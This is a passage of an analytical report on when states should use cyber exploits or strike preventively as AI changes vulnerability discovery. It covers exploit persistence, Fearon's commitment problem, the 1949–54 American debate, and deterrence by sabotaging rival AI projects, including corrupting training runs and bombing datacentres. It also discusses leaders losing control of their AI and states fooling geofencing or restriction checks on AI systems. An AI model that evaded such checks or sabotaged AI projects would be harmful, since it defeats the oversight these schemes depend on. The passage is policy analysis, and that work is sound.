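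Axelrod and Iliev do criticise one decision, arguing that China should have saved its power over rare earth exports for a more important dispute. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of these materials, which electronics makers need, and could probably have kept that power for years. In 2010 it stopped exporting them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China.

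### What the model leaves out

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to guide a decision, and that in a polarised government every situation seems high-stakes. They also point out that next year's stakes usually depend on this year's, whereas each roll of a die is independent of the last. A country in a crisis this year is more likely than others to be at war next year, and the die example leaves out this reason to save a capability.

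Their most important objection is that the model leaves out losses. After Germany learned of the alleged US tap on Chancellor Merkel's phone, relations continued to suffer even though the tap was no longer useful. Axelrod and Iliev had noticed a similar problem with Stuxnet. Its escape broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by software, and they suspected that the planners had not given this enough weight. The escape also alerted owners of American infrastructure to a danger they had treated as hypothetical, which the paper counts as a benefit.

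Paulson and Griffin's alternative leaves out the stakes. It adds up the expected gains while the operation stays hidden and the expected losses after the target finds it. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily over time, the owner should use the capability at once if the total is positive and never if it is negative.

The Stuxnet example uses a gain of 5 per period, a loss of 2 per period after discovery, a stealth of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9. The gains add up to 5 / (1 − 0.72), or about 17.9, and the losses to about 12.9. The total is positive, so the attackers should strike at once. But if the loss is 3 per period, the losses add up to about 19.3, which exceeds the gains, so the attackers should never strike. All the inputs are guesses, and no government could reliably tell a loss of 2 from a loss of 3 before an attack.

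The alternative also has faults. Its formula reduces the first gain to allow for the chance that the target has repaired the flaw before the attack, but not the later ones, so it still counts gains from an exploit that no longer works. Correcting this does not change the rule, because delay then reduces every gain and loss in the same proportion. A second version lets the gains rise and fall at random. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 histories and recorded which moment turned out best in each, but a real government has to decide without knowing how the gains will change. Larger swings favoured earlier use in one of their examples, but in the Stuxnet example they made immediate use the best choice less often.

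Adding losses to Axelrod and Iliev's model has a clearer consequence for premise 2. The future value lost by using a capability, w(P − S)V, can fall to zero but not below it, because using the capability does not make it last longer and its owner can always leave it unused. An exploit that will certainly expire tomorrow is therefore worth using today only if the use brings a net gain today. If sanctions or retaliation would outweigh the benefit, the owner should let the exploit expire. The die example doesn't show this because its lowest stake is 1, so every use brings some gain.

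Both models also have only one player, with no rival that holds exploits of its own, and both papers leave a two-sided game to later work. A rival that might attack first and destroy the access would lower persistence, which favors using the exploit sooner. A rival that could answer in kind would reduce the gain from use, which favors waiting. When both countries run the same software, an owner that saves a flaw also leaves its own computers exposed to anyone else who finds it. Reporting the flaw to the vendor would remove that danger, but the models include only the choices to use it or wait.

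### How long secrets last

Axelrod and Iliev had little data on persistence. They cited a finding that over three years only about 3 to 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered, and concluded that persistence would have been close to 1. But an exploit can also stop working without rediscovery, for example if a vendor accidentally removes the flaw while rewriting the program.

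A 2017 RAND study estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average. If they are lost at a constant rate, an exploit's chance of surviving a given year (its persistence) is e^(−1/6.9), or about 0.87, so about 13 per cent are lost each year. RAND also estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. Rediscovery would then account for less than half of the losses, although the two estimates measure slightly different things.

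An operation that depends on several flaws is more fragile than one that depends on a single flaw. If a program like Stuxnet needed all four of its zero-days, and each had an independent 0.87 chance of lasting the year, the whole program would have only about a 0.57 chance of lasting that long.

For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. If attacks are discovered at a constant rate, this implies a stealth of about 0.31 a year, which is probably too low because the average excludes undiscovered attacks. With these two historical figures, the best threshold is again 3 in the die example and 16 in the example with doubling stakes. The data from before AI therefore support waiting, especially for a state that expects a few very important events.

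AI models could change this by finding the same flaws sooner. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in the 2026 tests, and most organisations with early access to Mythos were using it to scan their own systems. Their repairs may also disable exploits that a foreign agency has been saving.

But these tests counted a model's successes and did not track how long older secrets survived, so they provide no new figure for persistence. A discovered flaw also has to be repaired before the exploit stops working. A study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30 per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities were still unpatched after a month. Military and industrial equipment may take much longer to patch because its owners cannot easily stop it for an update. An exploit against a popular browser could therefore now become useless much sooner than before, while one against an old pump controller lasts almost as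 long as it used to.

The model at least gives an estimate of how much AI would have to shorten the average life of an exploit before using it at any stakes became the best policy. With S = P/2 and the ordinary die, persistence would have to fall below about 0.49, or an average life of about 17 months, which is about four-fifths below RAND's average. With the doubling stakes, it would have to fall below about 0.19, or about seven months, which is more than nine-tenths below RAND's average.

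### Haste or patience when flaws are cheap to find

Axelrod and Iliev considered a milder version of this change in 2014, when a market in zero-days was growing and the best reportedly sold for more than $100,000. They expected more searching to lower persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work later. Lower persistence reduces the stakes needed to justify using an exploit, so owners use it sooner. By that reasoning, AI that makes vulnerabilities easier to find also pushes owners to use their exploits sooner.

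But their formula assumes that an owner who loses an exploit has nothing left. Suppose the owner has a probability r of finding a replacement by the following year. The chance of having a working exploit after a year's wait is then P + (1 − P)r. If AI halves persistence from 0.9 to 0.45 but makes r 0.9, that chance is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.95. This is higher than the original 0.9, so the owner can wait more safely even though each exploit stops working much sooner.

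Replacement also reduces how much using an exploit lowers the chance of having a working one next year, from P − S to (P − S)(1 − r). In this example the expected loss from use falls to about 0.4, so the owner should use the exploit for even the smallest gain. In an ongoing war or continuous espionage, owners therefore use exploits more often when new ones are easy to find. But a government at peace has less reason to start a conflict just to use an exploit that is about to expire, since it will probably have another one next year.

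This reasoning depends on a large supply of flaws. Axelrod and Iliev were optimistic about the supply, citing more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, with each new version adding more. If defenders use AI to remove flaws faster than programmers introduce them, both r and persistence will fall. With r at 0.2 and persistence at 0.45, an owner who waits a year has only a 56 per cent chance of having anything that works, which makes premise 2 much stronger.

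A new flaw may also be useless without access to a system that has it. A fresh exploit would not have replaced the access and knowledge of the equipment that Sandworm gained while preparing its first attack on the Ukrainian grid. So r should be the chance of rebuilding the whole operation, which is probably far lower for a power station than for an office computer. An agency can estimate r from its own records of how long it took to get back into each target that shut it out.

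## Acting before a rival catches up

A government with plenty of working exploits may still fear losing its lead if its rival's machines are improving faster than its own. Premise 3 of the act-now argument is that the rival will catch up or overtake, and in AISI's cyber tests some freely downloadable models were only months behind the closed ones. Whether the rival's progress gives the leader a reason to attack depends on how much and how quickly it would change the balance between the two states, and on whether they could agree on something better than fighting.

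### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes pre-emptive attackers, who would rather strike first than second, from preventive attackers, who would rather fight sooner than later. Its standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Its examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

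International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one. Levy also saw a difference in aims. A government that pre-empts may prefer to avoid war but feel it has no choice, whereas a preventive attacker wants the war, in the sense that only enormous concessions would stop it.

RAND uses a separate term, "operational preemption", for acting before the enemy does in a war that has already begun. For example, an air force might disable a radar network the night before an expected raid. Much of the early use that officers might want to make of sabotage software is operational preemption, which doesn't depend on the arguments about rising rivals that follow.

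Striking first is tempting when it brings a large advantage, as it might with secret software that blinds the other side's defences. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) compared this to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can prove that he won't.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. State A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if its share is at least that large. B wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.5. Together they need 1.1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. If war cost each side 0.2, they would need only 0.5 and 0.4, and a stable peace would be possible. In general, peace breaks down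 when the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second (here 0.3) is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

Fearon doubted that an advantage in attacking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that the advantage makes other disputes harder to settle because it leaves fewer workable agreements. Political drawbacks also deter governments from attacking first. According to RAND, they outweighed considerable military advantages when Israel decided not to attack Egypt first in October 1973.

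### Why a rising state's promises fail

Preventive war is hard to explain because war is destructive, so there should be some agreement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon attributes it to a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because no authority above states can enforce the promise.

Suppose Veska and Tarn, the invented rivals of the first section, dispute the revenue of a strait, which is worth 1 in each of two periods. Veska is stronger now but expects to decline. A war costs Veska 0.1, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the revenue in both.

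If Veska has a 0.8 chance of winning today, fighting now gives it 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average. The most Tarn can offer for peace in the first period is all the revenue, which is 1. By the second period Veska's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, so a war then would bring it only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and Tarn has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to Veska, so it does better by attacking now.

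| Veska's chance of winning, now and later | Fighting now | Best peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.8, then 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If the war also costs Tarn 0.1, Tarn can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from it. A deal that gave Veska 1.55 and Tarn 0.45 over the two periods would leave both states better off than the war. But Tarn would have to leave Veska 0.55 in the second period, when 0.1 would be enough to keep the peace. Veska can see that Tarn will break the promise, so the deal fails even though both governments want it and neither has misjudged the other.

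If Veska's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, peace is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and Veska should not attack. The break-even point is 0.6. If its chance stays at 0.8, peace is better still, so a lead that lasts gives no reason for war. In an example this short, the size of the lead also has some effect. Starting with a 0.9 chance of winning, Veska would attack if it expected that chance to fall below 0.8.

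That effect disappears in a longer dispute. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the prize after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. For patient states facing a single lasting shift, his condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. The starting chance does not appear in it. If war would destroy a tenth of the value, a fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

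The speed of the shift in power matters because the rising state can compensate its rival only with what there is to share before it grows strong. If the shift is slow, the rising state can make concessions over several rounds of bargaining, but a sudden shift leaves only one round, and even conceding everything available then may not be enough.

In the first section's calculation, Veska had reason to attack only if it thought a later war very likely. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on a later war. He wrote that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In that respect, the case for preventive action is stronger than it appeared in the first section.

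Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example assumes that a victory today settles both periods. If Tarn recovered after one period and the second went as before, attacking would bring Veska 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, less than the 1.1 it can get from peace.

For code-breaking and sabotage machines, premise 3 matters in the theory only through its effect on the chance of winning a war. So far, such machines have changed that chance only modestly. German decrypts doubled the U-boats' contacts with convoys, but Germany still lost the campaign, and Russia failed to take Kyiv despite the cyberattack on Viasat. If losing its best exploit cut Veska's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75, peace would be worth 1.65 and war 1.5. Premise 3 could then be true, with Tarn about to catch up, and still give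 Veska no reason to start a war.

Much more powerful AI might produce a shift large enough to matter. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon to this case. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war before such systems arrive. (In this report's terms, a war to stop a rival from getting them is preventive.) The argument is sound if one side expects AI to change the whole military balance within a few years, but it does not apply to a lead in finding software flaws.

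### Whether states attack before they decline

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon quoted him with approval and thought preventive motives were more common than pre-emptive ones. Moltke, the German chief of staff, said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

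Germany's position in 1914 fits the commitment problem quite well. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He did not go so far as to say that the commitment problem caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, so fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war, rather than determined to have one.

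A list of wars cannot show how often fear of decline leads to war, because it leaves out the windows that closed peacefully. Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984) starts with the windows rather than the wars. Levy thought that Lebow's comparison dealt more with states that enjoyed a favourable balance than with states that feared decline. If so, it does not test whether fear of decline leads to war. In the two-period example, a favourable balance is no motive for war, so a state that lets such an opportunity pass is not evidence against the commitment problem.

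A fairer test would use cases in which leaders expected a large, fast decline, thought they could win now, and discussed whether to attack. The United States after the first Soviet atomic test meets the first condition and at least partly meets the other two.

### The American debate of 1949 to 1954

Only the United States had atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Marc Trachtenberg's article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954 is titled *A "Wasting Asset"?*, and the phrase fits the American stockpile, which would give less of an advantage with every bomb the Soviet Union built.

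Americans had already thought about using the lead. Gentile found that the idea of hitting an enemy who appeared to threaten a strategic air attack became widespread and influenced American plans after 1945. The Soviet test made the idea more urgent. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered a re-examination of American objectives "in peace and war" in light of the Soviet bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb, as the opening of *NSC 68* (1950) records. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting, thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured going to war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

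The idea failed partly because the attack would probably not have worked. The historian Holloway describes a committee that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up in 1948 to judge an atomic air offensive. In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, it reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs approved a war plan that assumed this. The air force had few bombs and struggled to work out how to use them. So although the United States had a monopoly on the weapon, its chance of a victory that would settle the future was far below 0.8.

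Gentile's second reason is that preventive war went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first. Leaders who favoured such a war were often cryptic about it, but a president would have had to defend it openly to Congress and allies.

By the time Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had a larger arsenal and had tested a hydrogen device. An attack now had a better chance of destroying its target, but the war would also have been far worse. In Powell's formula, both d and the chance of winning had risen. Historians generally agree that Eisenhower rejected preventive war, and the destructive power of the new weapons counted against it. He kept the option of using force first. When his advisers discussed a paragraph that flatly prohibited "aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory", he said that he would personally prefer to see it removed.

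Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who judged that the likelihood of preventive war was "close to zero" through most of the nuclear age, but that pre-emption was considerably more likely.

The Soviet Union caught up, as the advocates of early action had predicted, but the war they expected did not come. This doesn't prove that waiting was safe, since one of the later crises could have ended in war. Still, the advocates were wrong to treat the loss of the lead as a disaster in itself.

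The debate also shows that a state can have a large lead in a weapon and still be unable to win a war with it. The American advantage was greatest, as a ratio, when the United States had too few bombs to win. A state that leads in AI hacking tools could be in a similar position, with much better models than its rival but no access to the networks that would matter in a war.

### Sabotage in place of war

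Sabotage is a less drastic way to stop a rival from rising. Levy noted that a limited preventive attack involves fewer risks than a full one, and that states may use it more often when they don't regard war as inevitable. The raid on Osirak was such an attack, and Stuxnet had the same purpose but used malware instead of bombs.

In the two-period example, suppose Veska can try to sabotage the build-up that would otherwise cut its chance of winning to 0.2. If the sabotage works, the chance stays at 0.8, and Veska's position in the second period is worth 0.7 instead of 0.1. If the probability of success is s, the most Veska can expect from peace rises from 1.1 to 1.1 + 0.6s, leaving aside the cost of the sabotage. This exceeds the 1.5 that Veska expects from war when s is greater than two-thirds, so sabotage can remove the temptation to go to war if it is reliable enough.

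*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on this possibility. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

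The sabotage they had in mind ranges from covert cyberattacks to missile or bomb attacks on datacentres. They argued that because sabotage is relatively easy, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the leading AI powers. They combined MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen each country's own economy and armed forces through AI.

Under MAIM, the side falling behind threatens to sabotage the leader's project, whereas in the act-now argument the leader uses its own machines before it loses its lead. For the threat to hold the leader back, rivals must be able to see the project and damage it, they must prefer sabotage to letting it finish, and the sabotage must stay limited.

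#### Seeing the project in time

MAIM depends more on visibility than nuclear deterrence does. If Veska can see what Tarn is building and will certainly stop it, Tarn gains nothing by starting, and no sabotage happens. If Veska cannot see clearly, it may miss a real project or attack one that doesn't exist.

Political scientists had already found this problem in preventive war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Debs and Monteiro, who argued that such wars are explained by uncertainty about a rival's build-up, rather than by the classic commitment problem alone. Their main example is the 2003 Iraq war, before which the Bush administration believed Iraq had a weapons programme that did not exist. A government's denial does not remove the uncertainty, because it would deny having a programme whether or not it had one.

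Large datacentres are easy to find, but a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a translation program or a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a similar arrangement the "Threat of Sabotage", asks for red lines that rivals can monitor, that governments have clearly communicated, and that relate to an unwanted act. The trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues named, an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance, relates to an unwanted act but is harder to monitor, because it depends on intention. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had made such a bid.

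A limit on computing power would be easier to monitor. But nobody knows how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require, and the same paper lists this as an open research question. A more efficient training method could let a project reach those capabilities while staying below the limit.

#### Damaging it, more than once

The way a project uses computing also affects how vulnerable it is to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that large training runs, if they are necessary, could be relatively easy to sabotage, for example by corrupting the run. Developers who could spread the work over many smaller sites would be harder to stop, because a saboteur would have to find and enter more sites. Once training ends, the owner can copy the finished model's files to other sites, so sabotage even a month later may destroy nothing important.

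*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that big, state-backed projects would stay vulnerable to cyberattack. Their owners can afford to harden them, and AI may also improve surveillance inside the projects, so covert sabotage could become increasingly infeasible. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their range of threats extends to physical attacks on datacentres, which security software cannot stop. But *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

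MAIM also needs security to fall within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says projects must be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage. It is hard to see who would keep security at that level, since a company that learns of a vulnerability will fix it even if a foreign government was relying on it.

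A single successful operation may not be enough. Iran replaced its sabotaged centrifuges and went on to enrich more than before. Suppose, using invented figures, that each operation has a 0.7 probability of success and that each success delays a project by six months. Delaying the project by three years would take six successes in a row, with a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but in practice the chances would probably get worse because the defenders would learn from each attack.

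It is also hard to threaten a rival with a secret capability. A state that proves it can enter a rival's datacentre shows the rival what to repair, whereas a nuclear power can test one bomb publicly and still have the rest. Fearon described the same trade-off for Japan before its 1904 war with Russia, when Japan might have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it. A state can claim in general terms that it has a way in, but the rival has good reason to doubt the claim.

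#### Whether stopping it is worth the risk

MAIM assumes that a state would rather sabotage a rival's project than live with the result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why it might. The paper compares a race to AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, with a nuclear stand-off. In the nuclear case, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

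V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of the attempt. Let I be 1 and D be 100. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 102. With one chance in ten, it must be worth more than 910. The ability to retaliate keeps the threshold high, and both sides survive by waiting.

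The paper finds no equivalent of retaliation in the race to AGI, because it assumes that the first state to build an AGI that serves its purposes will dominate its rival in every domain. Setting D to 0 in the formula, with π still at one half, lowers the threshold from 102 to 2. Waiting is also dangerous, because if the leader loses control of its AI, the follower is ruined too.

This does not refute MAIM, whose threat comes before the project finishes, but it does make the consequences of detecting the project too late worse. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. A nuclear power would still have its submarines on the day its rival completed an AGI, and the rival would need time to use the AGI to develop weapons that could neutralise them. If the follower keeps some ability to retaliate, D is no longer zero and the race looks more like the stand-off the paper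 contrasts it with.

A less extreme forecast weakens the motive for sabotage in another way. A government that expects a rival's next model to bring faster drug discovery and somewhat better hacking has little reason to risk a confrontation over it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the methods for it in time. Leaders will probably disagree about how dangerous a project is until quite late, and by then its owner may have finished the part that was vulnerable to sabotage.

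#### Keeping sabotage limited

In the best outcome of MAIM, neither side sabotages the other. *Against racing to AGI* grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, while a race speeds them up. It also acknowledges that Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattack.

That order holds only while the milder steps work. A state that tries covert sabotage, fails, and believes its rival's project is months from completion has to choose between letting the rival finish and bombing a datacentre on the territory of a nuclear power. The target may also respond by sabotaging the attacker's own project, as MAIM permits, or by attacking something else, which MAIM was meant to prevent.

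*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, who argued that deterrence needs both a credible threat against a rival that breaks the rules and credible restraint towards one that keeps them. Under MAIM, a state that crosses no red line needs to know that its datacentres are safe. If its rivals sabotage them anyway, because they can do so secretly and benefit from it, the state might as well race.

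### How a leader could bind itself

A leader could also remove the reason for sabotage by making its promises believable. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its own new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack on it. In the old European balance of power, when one country gained territory, the others expected it to allow them compensating gains.

*Demonstrating Restraint* explores how the United States, as the leader in AI, could do something comparable. One option is geofencing, which makes a system work only in certain places. According to the paper, this would be easier to agree on than a system that refuses to carry out a first strike, because a geofenced system only has to determine its location, not judge what counts as a first strike. The paper expects each side to argue for conditions whose checks it secretly knows how to fool, though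 the simpler rule leaves less room for this.

Another idea is automatic degradation. If credible evidence showed that the United States had broken a promise, some of its own assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would stop working properly. In the two-period example, Tarn gains 0.45 by leaving Veska 0.1 in the second period instead of the promised 0.55. Veska could trust the promise if breaking it automatically made Tarn lose more than 0.45.

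The leader could get around the restriction by training new systems without it. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that discovering such training should itself trigger the degradation. But someone would still have to discover it, so the scheme depends, as MAIM does, on being able to monitor a rival's datacentres. It would also attract saboteurs, because a rival that forged the evidence could switch off American weapons without attacking them.

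## Believing that one side's machines are held back

If a rival used forged evidence to switch off a country's weapons, the country would look weaker than it was, because it could switch them on again once it had exposed the forgery. Premise 4 of the act-now argument is that a government can tell, despite such appearances, whose machines work and whose are held back by faults, sabotage, scarce parts or imposed restrictions. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is weak may start a fight it cannot win, and one that wrongly thinks its rival is ahead may attack out of fear or drop precautions it needs.

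### How long a machine stays held back

An advantage over a held-back rival lasts only until the rival fixes the problem, and the time this takes depends on the cause.

A fault may need only a small correction, but finding it is slow. A programmer could probably have corrected the addressing mistake in the 2016 Kyiv attack within days, though the hackers may have learned of it only when the attack failed.

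Sabotage that breaks equipment takes longer to undo, although Iran soon recovered from its losses at Natanz. The saboteur gains more time if the victim blames poor manufacture, because nobody looks for the real cause.

A shortage of parts can hold a country back for years, or only for weeks if it can buy them abroad. *US AI arms race*, a Hindustan Times article relaying New York Times reporting, cites American experts who think China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips. But the Trump administration has repeatedly changed its position on whether China may buy such chips from the American company Nvidia. A large sale could give Chinese developers chips within months that their own suppliers may not be able to make for years.

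A test by Anthropic shows that imposed restrictions can disappear fastest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of the test, which ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, through ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards set for three groups of users.

| Who the safeguards were set for | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
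|---|---|---|
| Users without special approval | 50 | 0 |
| Approved defenders | 46 | 4 |
| Approved teams that simulate attacks | 0 | 34 |

A foreign analyst who tested the version available without special approval would have recorded a score of zero, although the model could complete 68 per cent of the trials. Anthropic aims to answer applications from defenders within a few days, while its reviews of attack-simulation teams may take a few weeks. An intelligence agency in a crisis could presumably get an answer sooner.

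A government that wants to exploit a rival's weakness has to know what causes it. A restriction that the rival can lift in a week is no use to a state that still needs months to prepare its attack.

### Two beliefs and what follows from them

A government that believes its own machines work and its rival's do not yet work has a reason to act before the rival repairs them. This is the motive for preventive action on a short timescale, and it depends on the government expecting the repair. If the rival's machines were never going to work, the government could keep its lead without doing anything.

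The opposite belief, "theirs work, ours do not", can lead a government to lift its own restrictions, sabotage the rival's machines or seek a settlement. Lifting restrictions helps only if they are why the machines don't work, so a country short of chips gains little by dropping its safety rules. Sabotage could give a government time to repair its own machines, but it may have trouble carrying out the sabotage while they don't work. Good settlement terms are easier to get before the rival discovers the weakness, although a sudden interest in talks may reveal it.

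Both beliefs can be correct at once. If Tarn's machines are down while Veska's are working, Veska has a reason to hurry, and Tarn has a reason to fear that Veska will.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling analysed this kind of fear in a 1958 essay, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may think that the burglar wants to shoot, and the burglar may think that the householder thinks so. Either of them may then fire in what he thinks is self-defence.

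A small example shows when such fear leads to an attack. The numbers are Veska's payoffs, and Tarn's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Tarn waits | Tarn strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Veska waits** | 4 | 0 |
| **Veska strikes** | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Let q be the probability Veska assigns to Tarn striking. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − q) to Veska, and striking is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Waiting is better as long as q is below 1/2.

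Suppose Veska comes to believe that Tarn's machines are temporarily out of order, so that a first strike would meet less resistance and bring 3.8 instead of 3. Striking is then worth 3.8(1 − q) + q, and waiting is better only if q is below 1/6. A Veskan government that put q at 25 per cent would have kept the peace before it heard about the breakdown but would attack afterwards, even though Tarn has done nothing threatening and Veska still wants peace most.

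Tarn can follow the same reasoning. If it learns that Veska knows about the breakdown, it may conclude that an attack is more likely than not. If Tarn still has missiles or aircraft that keep its own payoffs as they were, it should then strike first. Veska can foresee this and raise its estimate of q.

A country with broken machines is less able to strike, which lowers q during the breakdown, but Veska may look beyond that period. Suppose Tarn cannot strike at all until it has made repairs. Attacking now brings Veska a certain 3.8, while waiting brings 4(1 − q), where q is the chance that Tarn strikes after the repairs. Attacking now is better if q exceeds 5 per cent. This assumes that the attack settles the dispute for good. If Tarn could recover and take revenge, an attack would be worth less than 3.8.

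The calculation changes again if the breakdown may be a trick. This version returns to the original game and assumes that attacking a Tarn that is only pretending its machines have broken down brings Veska 1, even if Tarn had not planned to strike. If Veska thinks the breakdown is as likely to be fake as real, a first strike against a waiting Tarn is worth (3.8 + 1)/2, or 2.4. The limit on q rises to about 0.62, so Veska has more reason to wait than if it had never heard of the breakdown. The news makes an attack more attractive than before only if Veska is more than about 71 per cent sure that it is true. The payoffs are invented, but in any version of the game the temptation to strike first depends on how confident Veska can be about the state of Tarn's machines.

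### Why the belief is hard to check

Tarn could end the doubt by showing Veska an exploit that works, but Veska could then repair the flaw.

Brendan Green and Austin Long examined this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), an article about secret military capabilities in peacetime. A state that reveals such a capability may gain political influence or deter an attack, but it also gives its rival a chance to develop countermeasures. They argued that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they have close substitutes for it and expect the rival to respond slowly or ineffectively. If so, AI models that find flaws easily should make states more willing to reveal some of their exploits. But if Tarn reveals an exploit, Veska learns only that Tarn had that one and still has to guess how many are left.

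Silence is weak evidence that a state has no working sabotage program. Suppose Veska thinks there is an even chance that Tarn has one, and that a state with such a program would show no sign of it in nine years out of ten. A year without any sign lowers the chance only from 50 to about 47 per cent (0.45/0.95). A failed attack is stronger evidence that Tarn lacks a working program, though it may only mean that one team chose a bad target.

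Public statements are unreliable because officials have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the general who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment. A Chinese analyst who relied on the senator would conclude that America had a machine that could break into the best-protected networks within hours, but the official's account would suggest only a very good vulnerability scanner.

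### The KGB's computer model and Germany's nerve agents

Two historical cases show that wrong beliefs about a rival can push a government towards attack or away from it. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began an operation named RYAN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing to strike first, such as lights burning late in government buildings.

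The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet experts considered their country safe at 60 or above. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

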